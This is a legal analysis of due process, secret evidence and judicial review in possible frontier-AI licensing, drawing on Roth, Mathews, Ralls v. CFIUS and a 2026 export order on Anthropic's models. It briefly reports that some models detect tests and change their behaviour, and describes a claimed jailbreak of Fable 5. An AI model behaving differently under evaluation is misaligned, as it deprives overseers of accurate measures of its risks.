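# Classified and proprietary evidence in AI license proceedings

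## What an AI license denial might rest on, and what due process asks of it

In administrative law, secret evidence is material that an agency bases a decision on but withholds, in whole or in part, from the person or company concerned. American agencies have relied on it in decisions about pilots, telephone carriers and foreign buyers of American businesses. Secret evidence would also become an issue if Congress required a license for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. No such statute existed as of December 2026, although members of Congress had introduced bills. The executive order that President Trump signed that June disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner article *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

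In a license proceeding, an agency decides whether to grant, refuse or revoke permission for an activity. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which sets the default rules for federal agencies, defines a license broadly to include any permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", so a requirement that developers get "clearance" before releasing a model would count. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, considers requiring approval before training, before a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), and before customers get access over the internet.

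The agency would probably rely on model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might, for example, give the model a copy of a company network and see whether it can break in without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends such tests for assessing potentially dangerous behavior, as the research institute IISD noted in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* (2026). The result depends on the version of the model, the tools it has, the number of attempts and the safeguards switched on, so a developer that can find out what the evaluators did has plenty to dispute.

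### Four kinds of evidence

Much of the file would be the applicant's own confidential data, including weights, training methods and internal test results. The agency would have to keep this data from competitors and the public. Even the voluntary access that the June order invites comes with confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure protections, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). A denial based on this material raises little difficulty about notice, because the applicant knows its own data. But the applicant may not know how the agency interpreted the data, and that analysis can be as decisive as the data itself.

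With undisclosed government tests, the agency or an intelligence body keeps the questions, scoring rules and passing mark secret from every developer. It has good reason to, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean very little. An agency could keep the tasks secret but still disclose that a model failed a test of hacking skill, and by how much. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), warned that developers may get limited insight into the classified tests planned under the June order and limited ability to challenge the results.

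A denial might also rest on the trade secrets of a rival or an outside evaluator. The agency might compare the applicant's safeguards with a competitor's, or use results from a testing company whose product is its collection of tests. The rival or evaluator owns the secret, and the agency holds a copy. The applicant is the last company the owner would want to read it. But the harm from disclosure is commercial, and a court can often contain it by controlling who reads the material.

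Classified intelligence might indicate that a foreign service has stolen the developer's weights, or that an investor answers to a foreign government. The executive branch withholds it from anyone without a security clearance and a need to know, which normally excludes the company's executives and lawyers. Sometimes even describing the evidence would expose the person or device that supplied it.

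A document can belong to more than one of these groups. A government hacking test may be classified, and an intelligence report may contain a rival's trade secrets. An agency that withholds such a document should have to say which reason for secrecy applies to each part.

### Whether the company has a protected interest

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. A court hearing a challenge to an AI license denial would ask whether the company had a protected interest, what procedure due process required, and when the agency had to provide it. A company without a protected interest has no constitutional claim to any procedure.

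In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the leading case on protected interests, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled a teacher to neither reasons nor a hearing when a state university declined to rehire him. Wisconsin State University–Oshkosh had hired David Roth for one academic year and gave no reason for not keeping him on. The Court looked to the nature of Roth's interest in the job rather than its weight. A property interest requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement" that comes from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute or the terms of an appointment. Roth's appointment ended on June 30, and nothing in state law limited the university's freedom to let him go. The Court did reject an older distinction between rights and privileges, under which the government could have treated a license as a favor. *The New Property* (Reich, 1964) had already listed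 licenses among the forms of wealth that government hands out.

A company losing a license it holds has a firmer claim than a first-time applicant, because the government has already granted the license on stated terms. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold a hearing before it suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident. An applicant's claim rests only on the statute and depends on how much discretion it leaves the agency. If the agency must license any model that passes listed tests, a developer whose model passed can argue that the agency owes it a license. If the agency may license a model when it judges release to be in the public interest, the developer can do little more than hope for one. *Goldsmith v. Board of Tax Appeals* (1926), which the Court cited in a footnote in *Roth*, lies in between. The Board had published rules on who was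 eligible to practice before it but kept discretion to turn people away, and Chief Justice Taft wrote that an applicant still had an interest that called for notice, a hearing and a chance to answer. The Court decided *Goldsmith* on other grounds, so it is weak support, but a developer refused under a partly discretionary statute would still cite it.

Discretion also decides most disputes over renewal. Winders (2018), in *Administrative License Renewal and Due Process*, describes two rulings by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court found no protected interest in renewing an expired bingo hall license, because the city had unfettered discretion to refuse. It did find one in a rental license whose holder had only to meet three objective criteria. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to let AI licenses lapse unless renewed on time, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement.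 They also suggest that money spent on a model before training could create an expectation of entitlement. That seems doubtful after *Roth*, which held that a one-sided expectation does not create a protected interest. It may matter more whether each new model needs its own license. If it does, a developer that has released five models with approval is still a first-time applicant for the sixth.

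A company might instead claim a liberty interest. The Court in *Roth* said the case would have been different if the university had accused the teacher of dishonesty or barred him from other state teaching jobs. A public finding that a developer hid test results would be an accusation of dishonesty. But the remedy is only a hearing to clear one's name, and the government may still refuse the license afterward for other reasons. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court also narrowed the claim by requiring the loss of some legal right or status in addition to the harm to reputation.

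### What procedure is due

Once there is a protected interest, courts decide how much procedure it calls for by a balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will produce a wrong result, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

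Eldridge was receiving disability benefits. A state agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, wrote to him with its reasons for thinking he had recovered, and invited a reply. It held no oral hearing before the payments stopped. The Court found this sufficient because he could have a full hearing afterward.

For an AI license, the private interest would be mainly the commercial value of the model. The Court in *Mathews* thought Eldridge's potential loss tolerable partly because he would receive back payments if he won. A developer that won could not recover the months in which its model would have led the market. But a company with other products on sale would face far less hardship while it waited than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who stood to lose the means to live. The Court required a hearing close to a trial for those recipients.

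An AI license case would differ most from Eldridge's in its risk of error. The disability process relied mostly on routine reports by physicians who had examined the patient. Model evaluation has no comparably settled practice. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its account of an international meeting of evaluators in San Diego, wrote that the field had yet to settle on best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to models alone. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior, according to a press release for Bengio's report that the news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That problem probably leads to wrong approvals more often than wrong denials. Wrong denials are more likely to come from ordinary mistakes by evaluators, such as testing an early version, switching off safeguards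 that the developer would ship, or marking an answer as dangerous when the instructions in it do not work. Disclosure would be valuable under *Mathews* mainly because the developer is well placed to catch such mistakes. A court would, however, assess the risk of error across license decisions generally, not in one developer's case alone.

The government's interest in *Mathews* was largely financial. An AI agency would invoke public safety, the protection of intelligence sources and the need to keep its tests usable. A court ought to consider these arguments separately. A model's danger is a reason to refuse the license, but the agency can justify withholding evidence only by showing that disclosure itself would do harm.

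*Mathews* is good authority for denying a developer an oral hearing but much weaker authority for withholding the agency's file. Agencies like to cite the case for the flexibility of due process, and the opinion does give substantial weight to administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair. But under the written procedure the Court approved, the agency gave each recipient a summary of the evidence and let the recipient's representative read everything it relied on. The Court also repeated an older formula for the essence of due process: "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

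### When the procedure must come

Ordinarily the government must give notice and some chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. The Court in *Roth* recognized an exception for "extraordinary situations" that justify postponing the hearing. Mark and Scher give the seizure of diseased food and the wartime seizure of an adversary's property as examples. They expect that if a model posed imminent danger, a court would let an agency cancel the license first and hear the developer later.

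That argument is persuasive for a model already in use but applies poorly to a first refusal, because the model stays unreleased while the developer answers. Postponing the hearing also helps only with urgency. A report that was classified when the agency acted will usually still be classified at the later hearing, so the developer will be no better able to answer it.

### What statutes add to the constitutional minimum

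Congress can require more process than the Constitution does, so a company without a constitutionally protected interest can still claim any procedural rights a statute gives it. Under section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency that wants to withdraw a license must first give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue and an opportunity to comply. This duty does not apply if the holder acted willfully or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", an exception that an AI regulator would readily invoke. As Winders explains, courts read this provision as a second chance, not a right to a hearing, and they do not apply it to a license that simply expires. But a holder that applies for renewal on time keeps its license for a continuing activity until the agency decides. A first-time applicant gets less, chiefly judicial review and, under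 section 555, prompt notice of a denial.

The Act requires a trial-type hearing, with an administrative law judge and cross-examination, only where another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Winders cites an estimate that perhaps 90 percent of agency adjudications fall outside that category. Even an AI statute containing those words might not guarantee such a hearing, because the Act exempts decisions that rest solely on "inspections, tests, or elections", as well as the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions. An agency that denied a license only because a model failed an evaluation could argue that the exemption for tests covers the denial.

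### Tools for handling secret evidence

In ex parte, in camera review, a judge privately reads evidence that one side submitted and the other does not see. The judge can check whether a document supports the agency's account of it, but there is no opponent to point out, for example, that the evaluators tested the wrong version of the model.

An unclassified summary states what classified evidence shows in a form the agency can give to the affected party. The more detailed the summary, the more useful it is, because a developer can answer the charge that its model wrote working code for an attack on a power grid, but not the charge that the model raises national security concerns. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence itself, which is distinct from a summary of classified evidence.

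Cleared counsel is a party's own lawyer who holds a security clearance and may read material that the client may not. *Mathews* involved an earlier, milder version of this arrangement, in which benefit recipients could not personally examine the medical reports in their files but could send any representative, even a friend, to do so. The Court called that restriction "not significant". Cleared counsel face a tighter restriction because they cannot ask the client's engineers whether a classified test result makes sense.

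A protective order gives named people access to confidential material and forbids them to pass it on or use it for other purposes. It suits trade secrets best, because the applicant's outside lawyers and hired experts can study a rival's data without the applicant's own employees seeing it.

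## Classified benchmarks and the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the federal government came closer than it ever had to refusing an AI license on undisclosed evidence. On June 2 President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified test for frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a license. The department gave almost no reasons for the requirement, which lasted eighteen days and ended in a negotiated settlement.

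### A threshold that developers cannot read

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The process sets a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

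Coverage creates no legal duty. A developer may ask whether a model it is building would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits. The consultancy FGS Global, in its *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), described the order as a compromise between officials who wanted mandatory reviews before release and those who wanted faster development.

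A developer that wants to see its own results has few grounds to demand them. Agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", and the order's closing provisions rule out any enforceable right against the government. The disclaimer about licensing covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, which included export control.

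Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026), in a law-firm briefing, note that the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois define the models they cover by computing power. A developer can calculate before training whether its model will meet such a threshold. With a classified benchmark, it cannot run the test itself or judge whether removing some training data would lower the score enough. If the NSA finds that a model is covered, the developer cannot argue that the threshold is in the wrong place, or that a competitor's model with the same skills fell below it. Employees with security clearances could read the threshold, but they could not tell their uncleared colleagues what to fix.

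The government has a reason to hide the threshold as well as the tasks, since the threshold may reveal which attacks its own networks cannot withstand. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted Anthropic's model locked down until the national security apparatus was better protected, perhaps within weeks. If that was the standard, the result depended partly on the government's defenses, about which Anthropic had no evidence to offer.

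While the program is voluntary, a developer loses little by not knowing the threshold. If Congress added a licensing requirement to the program, the threshold would become a legal requirement that the regulated companies could not read.

### The June 12 letter

The new benchmarks were probably not the basis for the export order on Anthropic's models, because the agencies were only ten days into their 60-day deadline. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos that it had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required the company to get an individual license before exporting either model to any destination or letting any "foreign person" use it anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs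 on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the News Times. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security, a legal journal, reported that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

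The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), allows Commerce to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no supporting facts, and the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, but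 the letter applied to every foreign national, including a customer's employees in Canada.

Lawyers also doubted that the statute authorized the order. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or a customer's remote use of one as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the opposite view of cloud software. It also cites a pending bill that would give the department the power it claimed in the order. A challenger can make these arguments without seeing any secret evidence. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, did so in a suit filed on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington.

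### What the company was shown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, reported that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. The government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could spot them without a jailbreak. It had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and it responded on that assumption.

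The guess may have been wrong. The official who spoke to Axios said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, whereas Anthropic's statement defended the safeguards on Fable. Thousands of hours of testing on Fable's safeguards would be a good answer to a concern about Fable but largely irrelevant to one about Mythos. A two-sentence notice naming the model and the technique would have made clear which concern was at issue.

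Officials later gave yet another basis for the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Pressed on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter.

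If both accounts are right, the government had at least two kinds of evidence, an outside company's report and its own evaluation. Anthropic had apparently seen at most the outside report when it shut the models down. It may have learned much more afterward, since its technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15 and talks continued daily, but what officials disclosed in those talks is not public. It is also unclear whether any of the evidence was classified. Classification matters for *Mathews* balancing because an unclassified technical report is easy to hand over, and Anthropic's engineers could have checked it.

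### An ending without findings

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. His letter listed those partners in an annex and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, citing an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

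Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but the June 26 letter did not explain that phrase, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted. The word "now" in the withdrawal implies that something had changed since June 12. In a letter that Frenkel and Swanson described for The New York Times, Lutnick credited steps that Anthropic had taken with the government. However, there is no public finding on how serious the original jailbreak was, and the next developer to receive such a letter will have no reasoned decision to cite.

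OpenAI's case produced even less on paper. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning research group Center for American Progress, reports that the administration cleared a broad release on July 8. A company that agrees to a request has very little to challenge in court, because there is no order and no administrative record, meaning the evidence and reasoning before the agency when it decided. The government can also reply that the company chose to delay.

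The Center reports that in early August the administration finalized the framework that was supposed to make such requests predictable, but declined to make it public. The framework therefore did not help outsiders understand the requests.

### What review export law allows

An ordinary licensing agency would have had to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, export-control functions are exempt from sections 551, 553 through 559 and 701 through 706 of that Act, subject to exceptions in two other provisions. A company therefore loses the notice rights in sections 555 and 558(c) and the usual court review, in which a judge can set aside a decision as arbitrary or unsupported. The exemption applies even when every document in the file is unclassified.

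A company can still argue, as Legion did, that Commerce went beyond the statute altogether, though the government is likely to answer that Congress meant to keep courts out. The company can also argue that it was denied due process, because Congress cannot exempt an agency from the Fifth Amendment. The minimum process the Constitution requires therefore matters much more in export control than in most licensing, where a developer would rely on the statute first.

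Anthropic had a fairly strong claim to a protected interest. It was already selling both models and had not needed a license to do so, so it resembled a license holder more than a first-time applicant. The government's best answer would have been that urgency justified postponing the hearing. But according to the News Times article, the letter remained in force "until further notice" and described only how to apply for a license. Applying is a poor substitute for a hearing when the applicant does not know what it has to disprove.

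The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export license applications, but Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. If their approval had been required, one of them might have asked whether other models could do the same thing, as Anthropic argued in its main objection.

Section 4820(h) of the same title, as given by FindLaw, also requires Commerce to withhold from the public any information it obtains in connection with a license application, a reporting requirement or enforcement, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. This protects developers, whose applications for frontier models would contain details very valuable to rivals. The rule concerns public disclosure, and its wording does not forbid Commerce to show a company the evidence against it. The case is harder when the evidence is a report from another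 business. If Commerce obtained the jailbreak claim in the course of enforcement, the business that made the claim could invoke the same protection, and Anthropic would have to argue that it was not simply a member of the public.

The rule also restricts access to past decisions, so a developer that suspects unequal treatment cannot readily find out what Commerce accepted from a competitor.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

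The administration had a serious security argument. Models that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks are of interest to foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown criticized the letter's reach but accepted that the public record gave the concern a factual basis. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. A published rule would have taken months. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation did not equal more national security, and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary program.

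That last remark is the best evidence for the Center for American Progress's argument that the program is voluntary in name only. The Center says the government now sets the standards, picks the early users and decides when a company may release a model, which together amount to licensing without a statute. It worries that a president could favor a company in which his family had invested, and it cites the Pentagon's separate attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a reason for distrust. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

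Four House members, two Republicans and two Democrats, objected to the process without denying the risk. In a June 18 letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether Commerce had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem, and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary.

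In an August 3 letter from Sen. Schiff's office (2026), five senators wrote that a "black-box" process would push customers toward Chinese models. They asked what notice an affected company gets, how it can submit technical evidence and appeal, and how the government protects the company's confidential business information. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

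The Center's label describes the effects better than it describes the law. For eighteen days Anthropic literally needed a license, and OpenAI waited for clearance. But no rule required every developer to seek approval, and the order disclaims any such requirement. This informality hurts developers, because a licensing statute would at least identify a decision, a decision-maker and a deadline. The security argument is a persuasive explanation of why Commerce acted that evening. It is much less persuasive as a reason for not then sending Anthropic a written account of the jailbreak, because Anthropic had already taken the models down and the immediate danger had passed.

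### What the 2026 bills would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would replace the private letter with a formal procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order immediately. The developer would have 10 days to apply for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of applying.

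At that hearing the Secretary would have to give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill contains no exception for classified material. The drafters seem to have considered secrecy, since the same section allows the Secretary to redact the published version of a final order for national security reasons and to send Congress a classified annex. Read literally, the bill would require the Secretary either to disclose intelligence to the developer or not to rely on it. The Justice Department would almost certainly argue that Congress does not override the classification system by failing to mention it. The bill also provides no protective order for the hearing, although "all information" could include a rival's trade secrets. A court would probably have to supply the missing rules, but the drafters could do so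 more easily now by adding a paragraph on summaries and cleared counsel.

The bill protects developers' own secrets more fully. Independent organizations would assess the largest developers and report to the government, and those reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Public versions could omit trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity or national security.

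The bill is less generous on judicial review than on evidence. The federal district court in Washington would have exclusive jurisdiction to review a final order, under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and with an expedited appeal. No court could review a provisional order, which can last up to 45 days, until a final one followed. The controls on Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days, and under the bill a restriction of that length could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence.

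An exception covers claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It might not cover a developer's complaint that officials withheld a document in its case.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and would let developers sue over any other attempt. This probably would not have stopped the June 12 letter. Lutnick relied on the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same ground and argue that the bill does not apply.

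Obernolte's earlier proposal with Representative Lori Trahan, the House discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is less relevant here because its part on frontier AI lists sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers, but none on emergency orders or licenses for models.

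## Ralls v. CFIUS and the right to see unclassified evidence

Export law removes most of the statutory procedures a developer could use, so the developer has to rely on the Constitution. A leading precedent on what the Constitution requires in a national security case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence against it before ordering it to sell four planned wind farms in Oregon. This was the first federal appeals court ruling in a CFIUS case, according to the law firm Covington's *Update on CFIUS Developments* (2014).

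### The committee and the wind farms

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews deals that could put an American business under foreign control. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the Defense, State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. Under the 2012 rules, a buyer could file a notice before or after completing a deal, or not at all, but the committee could start a review itself. It had 30 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, and it could impose conditions in the meantime. To block a deal permanently, it had to refer the deal to the President, who had 15 days to decide. The statute required "credible evidence" of a threat to national security and barred courts from reviewing the President's findings and actions.

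A CFIUS decision is similar to an AI license denial because officials with access to intelligence predict a future harm and can stop a business from proceeding. CFIUS clearance is not a license, however, since a buyer could legally complete a deal without it.

Ralls was a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals who were executives of the Chinese manufacturer Sany. It developed wind farms to demonstrate Sany's turbines to American customers. As Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson recounts in the court's opinion, *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Ralls bought four companies in March 2012 that held land rights, utility contracts and building permits in north-central Oregon. Three of their sites lay within seven miles of a restricted Navy airspace and bombing zone, and the fourth lay inside it. The Navy used the airspace to test and train with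 drones, according to JD Supra's *Obama Administration Blocks Chinese Purchase of Wind Farms on National Security Grounds*. Ralls moved the fourth site at the Navy's urging, but the new location was still inside the restricted area. The government's lawyer later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines already stood nearby.

Ralls did not notify CFIUS until June 28, after the committee told it that the Defense Department would otherwise trigger a review. It filed a 25-page notice, answered questions and gave a presentation. On July 25 the committee ordered it to stop construction and stay off the sites, and on August 2 it added restrictions on selling them. Neither order explained the threat. On September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the companies within 90 days. Nobody had shown Ralls any of the evidence, so it had to guess whether the problem was the sites, the turbines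 or its owners, each of which would have called for a different answer.

### How the court decided the case

In October 2013, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Ralls in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. The judge found that Ralls had no protected interest and that, even if it had one, it had received enough process. The appeals court reversed both conclusions in July 2014.

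The court first had to decide whether the clause that shields the President's decisions from judicial review barred Ralls's constitutional claim. Courts apply such a clause to constitutional claims only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress wanted them to, and Henderson found none. The clause covers the President's action to suspend or prohibit a deal but does not mention the procedure before it. She relied partly on *Ralpho v. Bell* (1977), in which a commission paying claims to Micronesians injured in World War II had used secret evidence from outside the record. By statute the commission's decisions were final and not subject to review, but the D.C. Circuit still heard a claimant's complaint about that evidence.

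The government also argued that the case raised a political question, which courts leave to the President and Congress. Henderson agreed that judges could not second-guess the President's conclusion that the purchase was a threat. But Ralls was asking only to see the evidence and answer it before the President decided, and a judge needs no expertise in foreign policy to determine whether officials allowed that. A developer could use the same reasoning in an export-control case, because the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not mention constitutional claims.

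Ralls had a protected property interest because it had owned the companies under Oregon law since the purchase closed. The district court thought Ralls had bought them at its own risk, knowing the President might undo the deal. Henderson answered that the government cannot escape due process by announcing in advance that it may take property later. Ralls also had not waived its interest by failing to seek review before the purchase, because the regulations allowed a buyer to file afterward.

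She distinguished *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which a company had obtained a legal hold on Iranian assets under a government license that the President could revoke at any time. The Supreme Court had found that interest too contingent to support a claim for compensation. The distinction could hurt AI developers, since a license that an agency may revoke at will looks more like the license in *Dames & Moore* than ownership of a wind farm.

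The government then argued that the notice, the questions and the presentation had given Ralls enough process. Henderson disagreed because Ralls never had a chance to tailor its submission to the committee's concerns or to rebut the facts behind the President's order. By this standard, Anthropic's talks with Commerce officials in June 2026 would do little to satisfy due process unless the officials described their evidence.

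The court held that due process requires at least notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence the official relied on, and a chance to rebut that evidence. In a CFIUS case, the parties must receive these protections before the President prohibits the deal. The committee can provide them on the President's behalf, and the President does not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. Courts were still applying the due process rule in 2026, in cases involving Anthropic and Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors.

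Henderson wrote that due process does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. The government's lawyer said at oral argument that CFIUS and the President had relied on both classified and unclassified material. The government may also be able to withhold some of the unclassified documents under executive privilege, which lets the executive branch keep some of its internal information confidential. It raised the privilege for the first time at oral argument, and the court left the district court to decide whether it applied.

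The court also revived Ralls's challenge to the committee's August order, which had lasted 57 days before the President replaced it. Judges may hear a dispute about an expired order if such orders usually expire before courts can finish reviewing them and the same company could reasonably expect to face another. CFIUS orders could last 90 days at most, and Ralls planned to buy more wind farms. Anthropic could make a similar argument about the 18-day controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it will presumably release more models. It would still have to show some likelihood that Commerce would act the same way again.

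### The terrorism cases behind the rule

Henderson took the rule from cases about foreign terrorist organizations, which the Secretary of State designates under a 1996 statute. Designation blocks a group's American bank accounts, bars its representatives from the country and makes it a crime to give the group material support. The statute did not give the group notice of the evidence or a chance to comment on it. In 1999 Secretary Madeleine Albright renewed the designation of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran as an alias. Both groups challenged the decision.

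In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), Judge Sentelle held for the D.C. Circuit that the Council's claim to a small American bank account was enough to require due process. The government had argued that national security justified postponing any hearing. Sentelle replied that it had confused what the groups were entitled to see with when they were entitled to see it. Secrecy was a good reason to withhold classified documents, but not to wait until after the designation to disclose the unclassified ones.

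He drafted a short sample notice telling a group that the Secretary was considering designating it, that she would use classified information as well as a summarized record, and that the group could submit evidence. He could not see how sending this would harm foreign policy, but he allowed the Secretary to delay notice if she could show a "particularized need" in a specific case.

The People's Mojahedin petitioned for removal from the list in 2008, arguing that it had renounced violence in 2001 and given up its weapons in 2003. The State Department refused, and it provided the unclassified material, including a heavily redacted 20-page summary, only after it had decided. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010) that this was too late.

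The department called the mistake harmless because its main evidence was classified and the group could not have seen it anyway. The judges disagreed because the Secretary had relied on the whole record. They wrote that a convincing reply to the unclassified evidence might also have changed her view of the classified evidence. For example, during the lawsuit the department declassified a claim that the group had trained women for suicide attacks in Karbala. The group said this was implausible, but by then it could tell only the judges, who do not decide which intelligence sources to believe.

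The court sent the case back and told the Secretary to state which sources she found credible and which part of the legal standard each piece of information supported. A similar statement might help an AI developer more than many documents would, because a developer that knows which test an agency relied on, and what the agency thought it proved, can look for mistakes.

The judges left open whether an agency may rely critically on classified evidence that the affected party never sees. Earlier designation cases had not required an answer because the unclassified evidence was sufficient. Henderson concurred in the result but wrote separately that precedent had already settled the question in the government's favor. Four years later she wrote the *Ralls* opinion, where she stated flatly that classified evidence need not be disclosed. But the government had withheld even the unclassified evidence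 from Ralls, so the court could rule without considering what happens when the classified evidence is decisive. *Jifry* and *Al Haramain* address that problem more directly.

### The government's case for secrecy

The danger to intelligence sources is the government's best argument for withholding evidence. Sentelle accepted that a document that looks harmless to a judge may reveal much to a foreign specialist about how the United States collected the information. Early notice can also do damage, because a group that expects a designation can move its money, and a developer that expects to lose its license could publish the model's weights before the order arrives.

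Another practical objection is that disclosure takes time. In the 2010 case, the State Department had 180 days to decide on the petition, and its lawyer described declassifying the records of several agencies as extremely difficult and time-consuming. In *D.C. Circuit Holds that CFIUS Must Provide Due Process*, the law firm Jones Day expected the *Ralls* ruling to put similar time pressure on CFIUS. The President had only 15 days to act, so the committee would have to fit disclosure and rebuttal into its 75 days, leaving less time to investigate.

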